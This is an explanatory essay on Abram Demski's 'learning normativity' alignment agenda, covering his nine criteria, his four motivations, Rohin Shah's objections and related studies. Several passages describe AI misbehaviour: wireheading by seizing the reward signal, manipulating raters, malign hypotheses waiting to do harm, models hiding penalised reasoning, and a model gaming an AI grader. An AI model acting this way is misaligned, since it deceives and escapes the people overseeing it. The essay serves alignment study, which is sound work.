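# Abram Demski's "Four Motivations for Learning Normativity" and the case for machines that learn how to judge feedback

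## What does "learning normativity" mean, and why did it need a second post?

"Learning normativity" is a research proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. It concerns how a machine could learn correct behaviour from human teaching when no part of that teaching is fully reliable. Abram Demski introduced it in November 2020 in *Learning Normativity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and discuss work in progress. According to his MATS mentor profile, Demski is a research scientist at AFFINE, best known for *Embedded Agency* (written with Scott Garrabrant), and his recent work concerns when people can justifiably trust AI.

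Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the loose sense people convey with the word "should". The agenda post lists nine properties, which he calls criteria or desiderata, that a system would need in order to learn normativity. Four months later he published a much shorter follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), which gives four separate arguments for wanting all nine properties together and adds no new ones to the list.

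Demski wrote "Four Motivations" because he was satisfied with the criteria but not with his explanation of why they mattered. He felt that they were "not just a grab-bag of cool stuff", and that trying to meet them all at once pointed at something important. He had already admitted as much about his explanation in the comments under *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), his second attempt at a design that would meet the criteria. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, had suggested that something easier to satisfy might be enough. Demski replied that he stood by the list but had not yet explained well why every item was important, how the items connected, "or even, exactly what problems I'm trying to address."

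Demski posted the agenda on 11 November 2020, according to GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative reader for LessWrong, where the posts also appeared. A more philosophical companion, *Normativity*, came out a week later, *Recursive Quantilizers II* on 2 December, and the follow-up on 11 March 2021. GreaterWrong estimates that the follow-up takes five minutes to read and the agenda nineteen. Demski later put ten of his posts into a sequence, *Pointing at Normativity*, which starts with the agenda and ends with two much later pieces, *Complete Feedback* and *Judgements*.

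### Loss functions and the two alignment problems

Training adjusts a machine-learning system in many small steps to lower its score on a loss function, a formula that measures how bad the system's output is. A workable formula for a weather forecaster is easy to write, such as the squared difference between the forecast and observed temperatures. Nobody has such a formula for "be helpful" or "argue honestly", so engineers use a stand-in, such as users' ratings of the system's answers.

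Goodhart's law is that a measure that stands in for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal when someone optimises the measure strongly. A chatbot that learns from ratings may improve at first, because better answers get better ratings, but later learn to flatter users, because flattery also gets better ratings.

Alignment researchers usually separate two problems. Outer alignment means specifying a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system does not pursue some other goal. A good objective does not guarantee inner alignment, since a system can score well on it for reasons its designers would reject if they could see them.

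Value learning is a common response to the outer alignment problem. Designers have the system infer what people value instead of writing the values down. Demski does not reject this approach, but he thinks it leaves a similar problem, because somebody still has to specify how the system should make those inferences. Most of his agenda addresses outer alignment, and he offered what it says about inner alignment as a preliminary step in one possible approach.

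### Language as the model case

Demski's main example is how people learn a language. English has, to some degree, right and wrong usage, and a child learning it has several sources of information about which is which, all of them faulty.

One source of evidence about correct usage is what people say and write, but this contains slips and typos, so the child has to discount some of it as probably mistaken. Another source is rules. Native speakers can state some of them, and those usually hold, but linguists have spent careers trying to uncover the rest. The rule that English adjectives come before the noun, for example, is nearly always right but fails for "something blue" and "attorney general". A third source is the judgment of fluent speakers, who can generally tell whether a sentence is correct but are sometimes mistaken. Nearly everyone learns correct usage even though it could differ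 from each of these sources.

Statisticians call a proxy a "gold standard" when they treat it as good enough to count as the truth for the purpose at hand. Demski argues that language learners manage without one. He writes that the overriding feature of normativity is that "nothing is ever 100%".

He also uses this example to point out that people recognise correct usage better than they produce it. Someone who misspeaks can often hear the error and repair the sentence. A learner that judges better than it performs can use its judgement to train its performance, and may end up better than its teachers.

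In this respect, learning normativity differs from imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what people do. Demski's example was the 2020 version of GPT, OpenAI's family of text generators. A system trained purely to predict human text would, if it succeeded perfectly, make human mistakes, including typos, at the human rate. A system that had learned the norms behind the text would spell perfectly and argue clearly wherever the text called for argument. People could recognise its writing as better than human by their own standards.

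The contrast with value learning is less sharp. Demski holds that norms come from a complex negotiation between people, so a learner should not assume that correct behaviour is whatever maximises some set of values. For example, "colonel" is correctly spelled without an r, though nobody's preferences explain why. Demski also thinks a learner should treat human approval and explicit rules, like observed behaviour, as evidence but not as the final authority.

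### Does language have a correct usage to learn?

Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the agenda in June 2021, as part of an effort to bring something like peer review to the forum, and objected to the example. They argued that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Laying down rules for it is linguistic prescription, which usually has a social or political aim and has little to do with how people acquire a language. Norms also vary with the setting. Newspapers differ in how they require writers to treat facts, and readers of different genres of fiction suspend disbelief about different things. So a machine that surpassed people at language would be outperforming them at many tasks, each with its own norms, rather than approaching a single ideal.

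A commenter on the agenda itself had raised a related objection. The commenter suggested that the trouble with rules is that languages change, and that if French stopped changing, the Académie Française, the official authority on French, would probably have a pretty good set of rules for it. Demski granted that he had not been thinking about change, but replied that even if English usage froze today, frequency of use would still not reveal the rules exactly. People could state some rules but not all, would misstate a few, and would have further opinions about how to reason well about the rules. He added that this kind of reflection would itself change usage over time, even if speakers thought they were only correcting imperfections.

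That reply addresses variation over time, but the reviewers were mostly concerned with variation between settings. English frozen at one moment would still include both tabloids and law reports. The reply still partly works, though, because even within a single setting, such as contract drafting in one country, there are gaps between what drafters do, what the manuals prescribe and what an experienced drafter will accept. Those gaps are enough for Demski's argument. The objection is stronger against the idea that every piece of feedback is a good or bad reading of one target. When two competent editors disagree about a sentence, a learner has to work out whether one of them made a mistake or they were applying different standards, and the language example doesn't show how to tell. The reviewers accepted language as a good example of a learnable skill without a gold standard, so the dispute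 leaves the motivation for the nine criteria largely intact.

### The nine criteria

The criteria fall into three groups. In each group, Demski presents one criterion as the main one and the other two as related requirements. He warns that a design could make real progress on the main criterion without addressing the others.

The feedback group begins with *no perfect feedback*: the system must be able to learn even though any one piece of data may be corrupt. *Uncertain feedback* means that teachers can give feedback with a stated strength instead of as certain truth. Demski describes two ways to do this, both from probability theory. In a Jeffrey update, the teacher names the probability that the learner should end up with, for example that a picture is 90% likely to show a cat, 9% likely to show a dog and 1% likely to show something else. With virtual evidence the teacher supplies only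 the strength of the evidence, and the learner combines it with what it already believed:

new odds = strength of evidence × old odds

Suppose the teacher's label is treated as virtual evidence favouring "cat" by nine to one. A learner that started at 50% moves to 90%, and a learner that had good reasons to start at 10% moves only to 50%. A Jeffrey update would put both at 90%. Demski prefers virtual evidence because the teacher does not have to know the right final probability. Under either method, the learner can still decide later that the teacher was wrong, as contrary evidence accumulates.

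Neither method gives him the third criterion, *reinterpretable feedback*, which lets the system revise its interpretation of feedback as it learns more about the people who gave it. Suppose a trainee cook works under a head chef whose verdicts are occasionally wrong and sometimes come with an "I think". After a few months, the trainee has also worked out that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad, and that the chef's verdicts are least reliable just before lunch. (The ambiguity of "weird" and the effect of lunch are Demski's examples.) The trainee can now go back over old remarks and learn more from them. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski added two clarifications that are in tension. The system should be free to reinterpret feedback completely, but it should never reach a state in which it entirely ignores the humans who give it.

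A second group concerns levels of learning, which run from learning what to do, to learning how to judge that, to learning how to judge the judging, and so on. *No perfect loss function* means that the designers do not expect to write down a formula at any level that they would be happy for a system to optimise. *Learning at all levels* means that the system learns at every level and holds none fixed, since people can offer approximate formulas and useful feedback at each. *Between-level sharing* means that lessons from one level carry over to others, because an endless series of levels would otherwise need an endless supply of lessons.

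School exams have a short version of this structure. Pupils learn to write essays, examiners learn to mark them, and an exam board learns how to train examiners. The marking scheme is never quite right, and neither is the method for revising it. But some lessons apply across levels. "Don't reward flattery" is good advice both for an examiner marking an essay and for a board assessing its examiners. Demski's example is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, which he considers a good starting rule at nearly every level.

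The last group is about process. *Process-level feedback* is feedback on how the system reached an answer, rather than on the answer itself. *Whole-process feedback* extends this to every part of the system that can adapt its behaviour, including the part that handles feedback. *Learned generalisation* of process feedback means the system draws broader conclusions from particular corrections. When a person rejects a few hypotheses (the candidate models among which a learning system divides its confidence), Demski wants the system to learn which kinds of hypothesis are bad.

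A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. A teacher who marks only answers has nothing to correct, but one who looks at the working will object to the crossing out and expect the pupil to stop doing it with other fractions too. If the pupil also checks homework only against the answers in the back of the book, that habit needs correcting as well, because the bad method would have gone unnoticed.

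Demski thought each criterion was probably achievable on its own. But in the comments under the follow-up, he said that several demands may each have easy answers that cannot be combined. This made it more important to argue for wanting all nine at once, which he had not really done in the agenda. Perret, Shimi and Collman wrote that a reader of the agenda alone could dismiss the criteria as "nice to have", and they pointed to Demski's later post for the missing arguments.

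That post offers four starting points. One is outer alignment. If no loss function is good enough at any level, a system has to manage its uncertainty at every level and keep learning. Another is recovery from human error. People will make mistakes in the feedback they give, the objectives they write and the architectures they build, and they should be able to correct all of these later. A third is process-level feedback, which Demski considers critical for inner alignment and which still lacks a theory as rigorous as those for other forms of learning. The last is purely theoretical. Demski wants to extend learning theory so that its mathematical guarantees cover as many kinds of feedback as possible.

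## Why should a system learn the standards by which it is corrected?

Demski's first argument starts from a problem that value learning doesn't solve. Even if a chatbot infers what its users value instead of maximising their ratings, someone still has to specify how it infers this. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that this specification can fail much as the objective of maximising ratings did.

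One failure is wireheading, in which a system gains reward by taking over the reward signal instead of doing the task. Demski explained in a comment how a system could learn to do this. If it models where its reward comes from, it will predict best by tracing the reward to its physical source, such as a button that someone presses. The designer wants it to trace the reward to somebody's values, but that model may predict less accurately because people sometimes press the button by mistake. Manipulation can arise in a similar way if a system assumes that people want whatever their feedback indicates. This assumption predicts the feedback well, but it implies that talking someone into a different answer does no harm, because the person now wants the new answer.

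Demski also cites the no-free-lunch results of Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher. People's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, so behaviour alone does not reveal their values. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy hoping to win or may misjudge the odds. Both explanations fit every purchase, so observing more purchases won't show which is right. To infer values from behaviour, the learner needs some assumption about how people make mistakes.

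A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it:

probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × value of the option)

In Boltzmann rationality, β measures how reliably people choose well. Demski accepted that this assumption worked pretty well for the systems of the time, but it implies that the most common choice is always the most valued one. This fails when errors outnumber correct answers. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, though the answer is five. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that people prefer the wrong answer.

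Armstrong proposes giving the learner the right prior information, meaning the right beliefs to start from. Demski replies that somebody then has to specify those beliefs. The system could learn them from people too, but that learning process needs its own loss function. Each added level of learning seems to help, but somebody still has to write a loss function for it.

Demski therefore proposes that the system learn at every level. In the comments under *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he explained that information about the task belongs to the first level, information about what to value to the second, and information about how to learn what to value to the third. For the chatbot, examples might be "this answer is wrong", "users don't want flattery" and "an angry user's rating is weak evidence about the answer". The system does not have to keep these levels separate, as long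 as it can accept feedback of each type.

People can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of levels, and uncertainty at a high level creates uncertainty at the levels below it. If the chatbot has no idea how much to trust angry ratings, a one-star rating from an angry user teaches it almost nothing about the answer. If it is equally unsure about every other kind of rating, it can hardly learn at all. The system must therefore apply what it learns at levels where people can give feedback to levels where they can't, which is why Demski calls sharing between levels critical.

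A commenter on the agenda proposed stopping the regress at the assumption that someone is trying to communicate with the system. The system would then ask why the person chose this message over others. Players of the word game Codenames reason this way when they decide that the clue "blue" must point to sky and sapphire, because a teammate who meant sky and water would have said "weather". Demski agreed that his design lacked this kind of reasoning, but objected to making it the foundation because a system with one built-in model of communication might never get beyond that model's mistakes. The commenter largely agreed, and added that there was essentially no theory of how a system could get beyond its built-in model.

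The regress argument is strong against the stopping points people have tried, but it does not prove that every stopping point fails. Demski said he would be happy with a solution at some fixed level if anyone found one.

### Starting from human mistakes

Demski's second argument needs a weaker premise. Even if someone eventually writes an excellent objective, people will make mistakes along the way and want to be able to undo them.

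Mistakes in feedback lead to the same three feedback criteria as before, but mistakes in the objective have a different explanation. According to Demski, a designer who writes a loss function means something like "good things are roughly in this direction", but the loss function specifies exactly where the good things are, which is far more than the designer meant to assume. Learning at all levels lets people correct such overstatements wherever they occur, and sharing between levels again makes this learning practical.

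The two arguments differ most in how they treat whole-process feedback. In the outer-alignment argument, Demski observes that some criticisms are hard to express except as criticisms of the system's thinking, then extends such criticism to the whole system. When he starts from human error, he begins with the whole system because he doesn't want mistakes in its architecture to lock anything in. Suppose engineers give the chatbot a fixed filter that discards low-quality complaints, and the filter turns out to discard most complaints written in dialect. If users complain about this in dialect, the filter will discard most of those complaints too, so the problem can be fixed only if feedback can change the filter itself.

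In the first argument, people need learned generalisation because they cannot approve every thought process by hand. In the second, it also lets the system learn what kinds of error people correct, so that it can avoid similar errors before anyone points them out.

This second argument is easier to accept, since engineers in any field expect to make mistakes. It also offers less assurance, because people must notice an error before they can correct it, and the system must still accept correction when they do. Demski grants that a designer cannot avoid all assumptions.

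### What is a careless rater's verdict worth?

Both arguments depend on the system being able to discount feedback later, and one of the two kinds of uncertain feedback allows this better than the other. Suppose a system thinks there is a 0.30 probability that one of its answers is bad. A rater then calls the answer "bad", and the system treats the verdict as virtual evidence with a strength of four to one. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63. Later the system learns that the rater gave this verdict before lunch, when he is careless, and that his verdicts from that time are worth only 1.2 to one. It replaces the 4 with 1.2, and the probability falls to 0.34.

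With a Jeffrey update, the teacher would instead have told the system to end at a probability of, say, 0.80. That figure combines what the rater contributed with what the system already believed. Reaching 0.80 from 0.30 takes evidence of about nine to one, while reaching it from 0.70 takes less than two to one. When the news about lunch arrives, the system has no record of the evidence's strength and so can't replace it.

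These errors grow quickly as feedback accumulates. If five equally careless raters independently call the answer "bad" before lunch, a system that counts each verdict at four to one becomes 99.8% sure that the answer is bad. It should count each verdict at 1.2 to one, which would make it only 52% sure.

Virtual evidence makes the correction possible, but something else has to supply the 1.2. The strength of a verdict is a ratio:

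strength of "bad" = chance the rater says "bad" of a bad answer ÷ chance the rater says "bad" of a good one

If the rater normally says "bad" of 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, a bad answer is four times as likely as a good one to get that rating. If the figures before lunch are 60% and 50%, it is only 1.2 times as likely. To find these figures, the system needs to know which answers really were bad, and it has to learn that from other feedback, which may also be faulty. This is why Demski also asks for reinterpretable feedback.

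Learning to judge feedback involves more than changing weights. People who say they don't understand something often mean that they don't endorse it. A system may also learn from thousands of pictures labelled "fruit" or "vegetable" and later decide that the distinction isn't useful. Demski wants it to keep what the labels taught it about the pictures even after it gives up the categories.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out the mathematics of one way to reinterpret feedback. They start from a real case in which researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened, so that the system would learn that grasping the ball is good,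 rather than hovering in front of it.

In their model, an evaluator's rating is a sum over the behaviour's features, with the value the evaluator puts on each feature multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates several pieces of code and fails to notice a security flaw in one of them. If none of the other pieces has a visible flaw, the ratings fit any value for security flaws, including a positive one, and a system could learn to add flaws to its code. But the evaluator might also rate a piece that is the same in every relevant respect, and this time spot the flaw. If the first piece scores 1 and the second −2, the system can work out that the evaluator must value a flaw at −3, even though the evaluator was wrong about the first piece.

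This supports Demski's claim that faulty feedback can be very informative to a learner that understands the people who gave it. But the conditions are demanding, because the evaluator must notice each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time, and the designers must know what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré consider exact knowledge of those beliefs unrealistic. They show that a broader model can replace it if the model can represent the evaluator's true beliefs and values and the ratings leave no ambiguity within the model. To build one, they suggest prompting an AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of the model, but they tested neither idea. So their theorems solve the problem at one level but still depend on someone getting the model of the evaluator right.

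### Shah's objections

In the comments under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Rohin Shah doubted that adding levels would help. He asked what the point was of handling feedback at high levels if nobody ever gives any there. He also asked whether Demski would be happy with the same design limited to five levels if people turned out to be unable to give feedback at level six or above.

Demski replied that it depends on why people fail at level six. If they can't keep that many levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had received the feedback they would have given with better working memory, provided they would endorse that as an improvement. He warned that the most obvious way to extend human judgement to higher levels is to copy people's poor performance there, so the system has to learn explicitly that they don't want this. It can also take the way people reason at one level as evidence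 of what they would approve of at the next, while learning from cases where people don't endorse their own habits.

Demski also expected one piece of feedback to inform many levels. A correction at the third level is an example of the fourth-level skill of making such corrections, and so indirectly of the fifth-level skill of judging those who make them. Some advice, such as how to reason with probabilities, applies directly at every level. Shah found most of this plausible. But it makes the proposal depend on generalisation that people can't easily check, because nobody can mark the system's work at the levels where it has to extrapolate.

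Shah also questioned whether anyone needs a solution for all levels. Demski admitted that he had not thought much about necessity when he wrote the criteria, and was more interested in whether meeting them would be sufficient. But he argued that they are necessary as long as nobody has a real solution at a fixed level. His example was corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. A corrigible system is cautious about whether it has the right values, and about whether it is being cautious in the right way. Demski doubted that anyone could define this well at a finite level.

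Shah preferred to work in stages, using methods whose failures people could notice and fix before moving on to more capable systems. For example, a system might act freely only in situations on an approved list and fall back on a safe default everywhere else, while its designers gradually lengthened the list. He expected a fixed way of interpreting feedback to fail for a sufficiently powerful intelligence but to work for one that was merely far better than people, and that system could then help design the next.

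Demski worried that designers might not know how capable their system was. GPT-3 could imitate many people, which suggested to him that it was smarter than it appeared in any single imitation. Designers who underestimate a system may rely on safeguards that no longer work. Shah answered that designers could inspect and test a system extensively before using it, and that good safeguards might survive increases of many orders of magnitude in computing power, model size or data. The disagreement is partly about whether people can measure capability reliably and notice failures in time. If they can, Demski's scheme is one useful tool among others, as he acknowledged, but the case for learning at all levels is much stronger if they can't.

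Shah's third objection was that a crude training method can produce a sophisticated system. OpenAI's method for training summarisers on human comparisons assumes Boltzmann rationality, yet Shah thought it could also teach GPT-3 to interpret instructions sensibly. The trained model could then use that skill at all levels, much as people do. He worried more about whether the model had learned the intended concept. Demski answered that learning from comparisons cannot allow for errors that people agree they make, such as judging more harshly before lunch.

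Recent models offer some evidence on both sides. OpenAI, in its *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement, says the model handles ambiguous instructions better than its predecessors, filling routine gaps from context and asking questions when the answer could change the result. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, though it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. Neither a company's description of its own product nor a commentator's review is a controlled test. Mowshowitz's description fits Shah's prediction that the remaining problems would concern whether a model had learned the right thing. It also fits Demski's regress, since an AI grader is a learned standard that a strong optimiser can exploit.

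### How far do experts agree on a standard?

Shah and Demski assume that people can supply useful judgements to learn from. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how good such judgements are in a field with no answer key. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

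At first, two researchers who had judged the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When a researcher had "strong" confidence in a judgement after discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that experts agree with the labels in the resulting benchmark of 92 pairs 77% of the time.

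These percentages translate roughly into strengths of evidence. If two researchers judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs, and each verdict is four-to-one evidence for its answer. If they agree on only 53%, each verdict is about 1.6-to-one evidence. This assumes that every pair has a right answer and that the researchers don't share the same biases. Shared biases would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, and averaging more verdicts would not reveal them.

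The recorded discussions also help show whether people who disagree are making mistakes or applying different standards. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A learner should discount verdicts like these. But 21% of the disagreements came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. Treating those disagreements as errors would lose information about what each researcher considers good research.

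The results are mixed on Shah's question about high levels. Even first-level feedback was expensive and unreliable. But the study also produced a useful third-level lesson, which is that the researchers' stated confidence clearly predicted agreement only after they had talked. Before discussion, even "strong" judgements agreed with other researchers' only 59% of the time. A system that relied on stated confidence would have given those early judgements too much weight.

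AI models did worse than the experts. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. For comparison, *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for designing experiments, paid its experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began.

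Low scores on *TASTE* make it harder to assume that general ability brings an understanding of expert standards, but they don't refute Shah, because the benchmark doesn't compare training methods. Baig and colleagues also tried to teach the standards directly. Most models did better when they saw the written grading criteria, examples of the researchers' judgements, or both, but adding examples to the criteria did not always help. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as looking for techniques a particular researcher liked.

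Written criteria had limits too, since the models often failed to apply the experts' standard even when it was stated plainly. The criteria included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. The models saw this instruction, but when they compared two proposals written for the same question, their explanations still relied on the question 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though the size of that gain is uncertain because it comes from only 18 pairs.

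## Why judge the thinking as well as the answer?

Suppose a model picks the better of two research proposals, but for a reason its instructions ruled out. If people check only its choice, it still gets full marks. The third argument in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* is about faults like this, which people can find in the reasoning even when they can't fault the answer. Demski thinks wireheading and manipulation are faults of this kind. He writes in *Learning Normativity* that feedback on answers cannot eliminate them, but that people can still show a system examples of right and wrong reasoning.

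A model that defines reward as a button press can predict reward better than one that bases it on the person's values, so more data won't remove it. Demski suggested that people could penalise the button model directly for defining reward this way, using process-level feedback, which judges how a system thinks. They could also penalise a model that equates whatever people say with what they want, and favour models in which manipulation can corrupt their feedback. In both cases the system may lose some predictive accuracy, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up to follow people's judgements about reasoning.

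The argument also applies to inner alignment. A malign hypothesis predicts well but contains a process pursuing harmful aims. It can predict faultlessly until a bad prediction would do serious damage, so a system that judges hypotheses only by their predictions has no basis for rejecting it before then. Demski would let people object to what the hypothesis contains. He argues that in a system open to such feedback, all the internal workings can be corrected, and that inner alignment would stop being a separate problem if people could give the right feedback.

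Engineers can already add penalties when they train a neural network, but they have no rigorous general theory of process-level feedback. A commenter on the agenda described a more practical approach, in which a person working with an earlier version of the model would give feedback on how the current one thinks, and training would also teach the current model to imitate that oversight. Demski replied that he wanted a theory of how such feedback generalises, with limits on how much the learner can lose. He hoped the theory might then yield insights about neural networks.

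### Deleting one program at a time

A Bayesian learner spreads its confidence over hypotheses. Demski uses Solomonoff induction to show what goes wrong if people try to build such a theory by looking through those hypotheses and deleting the bad ones. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data, and a program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. As data arrive, the method drops the programs that predicted something else and scales up the weights of the rest. No real computer could run it in full, but theorists use it as a standard for ideal prediction.

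Programs that begin with the same stretch of code, or prefix, form a branch. A prefix can even define a new programming language for the rest of the program, so the programs in a branch may have a lot in common. If one of them turns out to be malign, the learner should treat the others as more likely to be malign too.

Suppose that four programs remain. Programs a1 and a2 share a prefix and have a probability of 0.30 each, while b1 and b2 share a different prefix and have 0.20 each. Someone finds that a1 is malign and deletes it. The other three add up to 0.70, so the learner divides each by 0.70 to make the total 1 again:

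a2: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43

b1 and b2: 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.29 each

Branch A's probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.43, but only because the branch lost a member. The surviving sibling, a2, is the program most likely to share the fault, yet its probability has risen. It is still one and a half times as probable as b1. People would have to find and delete every malign program themselves, and the learner would never find out what made those programs bad.

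### Adding a judge

The next idea is to add a second level of hypotheses that predict which programs are malign. People label a few programs, and the second level generalizes from those labels to the rest.

Suppose this judge starts with a 0.2 probability that branch A is tainted. Each program in the branch is malign with probability 0.9 if the branch is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. Before anyone labels anything, the estimate for a2 is:

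0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The estimate for a1 is the same. When someone labels a1 malign, the probability that the branch is tainted rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 0.69. The new estimate for a2 is:

0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65

If the label had been "benign", the estimate for a2 would have fallen to 0.12. One label therefore changes the estimate for a program that nobody has inspected. The learner can use these estimates by multiplying each program's weight by the chance that the program is benign. If the judge gives b1 and b2 each a 0.1 chance of being malign, a2 ends up with a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.43 after simple deletion.

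Demski still rejects this design, because nothing judges the judge. Without a reason to think otherwise, he expects second-level hypotheses to be malign as often as first-level ones. Suppose a rival judge assigns every program a 0.26 chance of being malign, regardless of its branch. Both judges gave a1's label the same probability, so the label is not evidence for one over the other. But after a1 is labelled, the rival still gives a2 a 0.26 chance of being malign. If the rival contains a process that works to protect a2, labelling a1 won't reveal it. People could label a2 as well, but the judge was meant to save them that work. Someone reading the rival's code might immediately see what was wrong with it, but a two-level system has no way to accept that feedback.

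A third level would only move the weakness up a level, so Demski asks for feedback that can apply to the whole process. If verdicts on one level serve as data for the next, the system can generalise from all of them. Lessons must also pass between levels, because when people want to avoid a pattern of reasoning at one level, they very often want to avoid it everywhere. This argument leads him back to learning at all levels, without relying on the regress of loss functions. He considers imperfect feedback and imperfect loss functions less important here, although a person who labels programs can make mistakes like any other rater.

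### How hard is it to remove the top level?

One commenter on the follow-up thought a couple of people working part-time could probably solve this in a few years. The commenter suggested that the system might keep a log of its thoughts, and that one component would read the log, judge it and modify the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter expected this to be expensive to run and thought the system might get stuck after a change that removed its ability to make further good changes, but neither problem seemed insurmountable.

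Demski agreed that the difficulty might not be a multi-year obstacle. He had raised it mainly because he expected readers to suggest an extra level. But he explained that the request is awkward because each hypothesis has to make claims about the world and also propose a way of evaluating hypotheses, and the learner's confidence has to take those proposals into account. Its confidence in a hypothesis can then depend on that same confidence. An observation also changes the learner's confidence in some hypotheses in the usual way, and then in others because its confidence in the hypotheses that rated them has changed. Demski thought this seemed to violate Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and said it was unclear how it should all work.

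A small example shows the danger. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the learner repeatedly resets their weights to the average of their ratings, counting each rating in proportion to the weight of the hypothesis that gave it. One hypothesis gives itself full marks and its rival none, while the rival splits its marks evenly. If the self-promoting hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.10, its next weight is:

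0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55

After another round the hypothesis has a weight of 0.78, and its weight keeps approaching 1 however badly it predicts. If both hypotheses give themselves full marks and each other none, the weights never change, so the ratings don't help choose between them. A workable design needs a rule that stops a hypothesis's high rating of itself from counting as evidence but still lets hypotheses criticise one another.

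Another commenter suggested starting from consistency. A theory that describes its own place in the world should rate itself well by its own aims. If it includes a belief and also the claim that this belief probably came from deception, one of the two has to change. The commenter thought that making a theory consistent in this way might also tolerate small errors in the starting theory, because many slightly different starting points could lead to the same result. But the self-promoting hypothesis is perfectly consistent in this sense, so consistency can't be the only test.

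### What can people see inside a model?

All of this assumes that people can recognise malign reasoning. Demski told a commenter that he was trying to design the system people would want to use if they had "magical transparency tools". In practice, he expects people to understand only simple cases, so the system would have to extend their judgments correctly to reasoning they can't follow. It would also have to start out benign, since a malign system could interpret the feedback in malign ways. Giving a bad hypothesis a low probability may not make it safe either. In the example above, a2 still has a probability of 0.22, and if the learner has to run a2 to find out what it predicts, a2 might exploit a flaw in the computer.

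Today's language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can reward individual steps as well as the final result. But the written steps may leave out part of what produced the answer, and penalising visible reasoning can lead models to hide it. Tools that read a model's internal activity could avoid this problem if they were good enough.

An unreliable tool can still provide useful feedback if the system knows how unreliable it is. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of malign programs and 10% of benign ones. If it flags a1, the judge's estimate that a2 is malign should rise from 0.26 to 0.53. Treating the flag as certain would raise the estimate to 0.65, which is too high. The third argument therefore depends on uncertain feedback more than Demski's description suggests.

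### A guarantee that covers only predictions

The fourth motivation is theoretical. Demski wants to extend learning theory as far as possible, and he thinks it is missing an account of feedback about hypotheses.

Learning theorists often look for a regret bound, which limits how much worse a learner can do than the best of its hypotheses. For a Bayesian learner the bound takes two steps to derive. The learner's probability for the data is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, so it can't be smaller than the contribution of any one of them:

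learner's probability ≥ starting weight of b1 × b1's probability

If a predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, this becomes:

learner's total loss ≤ b1's total loss + log(1 ÷ starting weight of b1)

With a starting weight of 0.20, the last term is about 2.3 bits. The learner can never be more than that amount behind b1, however many predictions it makes. In Solomonoff induction, the corresponding penalty for any program is its length in bits.

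The bound is most useful in the realizable case, where one of the hypotheses is true, because the learner then stays within a fixed distance of the best possible predictor. If every hypothesis is false, the learner only does about as well as the best of them, which may still predict poorly. Solomonoff induction covers every world that a computer program could generate, but no program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so it has no accurate hypothesis for a world that contains a Solomonoff inductor. It also predicts observations only in sequence and assumes unlimited computation.

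Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed, relaxes all of these conditions. It is a theory of what to believe about claims that a reasoner could settle by calculation given more time. Each claim has a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and the share's price serves as the claim's probability. Traders are strategies for buying and selling shares based on their prices. A separate deductive process keeps proving and refuting claims. The inductor sets prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

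Suppose the market trades a long series of claims about what slow programs will print, and 70% of the claims turn out to be true. If shares cost 50 cents each, a trader that buys all of them makes an average of 20 cents a share, and its profits grow without limit. To prevent this, the inductor has to raise its prices towards 70 cents. In doing so, it learns the frequency without running every program first. Demski values logical induction because one broad condition, ruling out unlimited profits like these, turned out to imply many other desirable properties.

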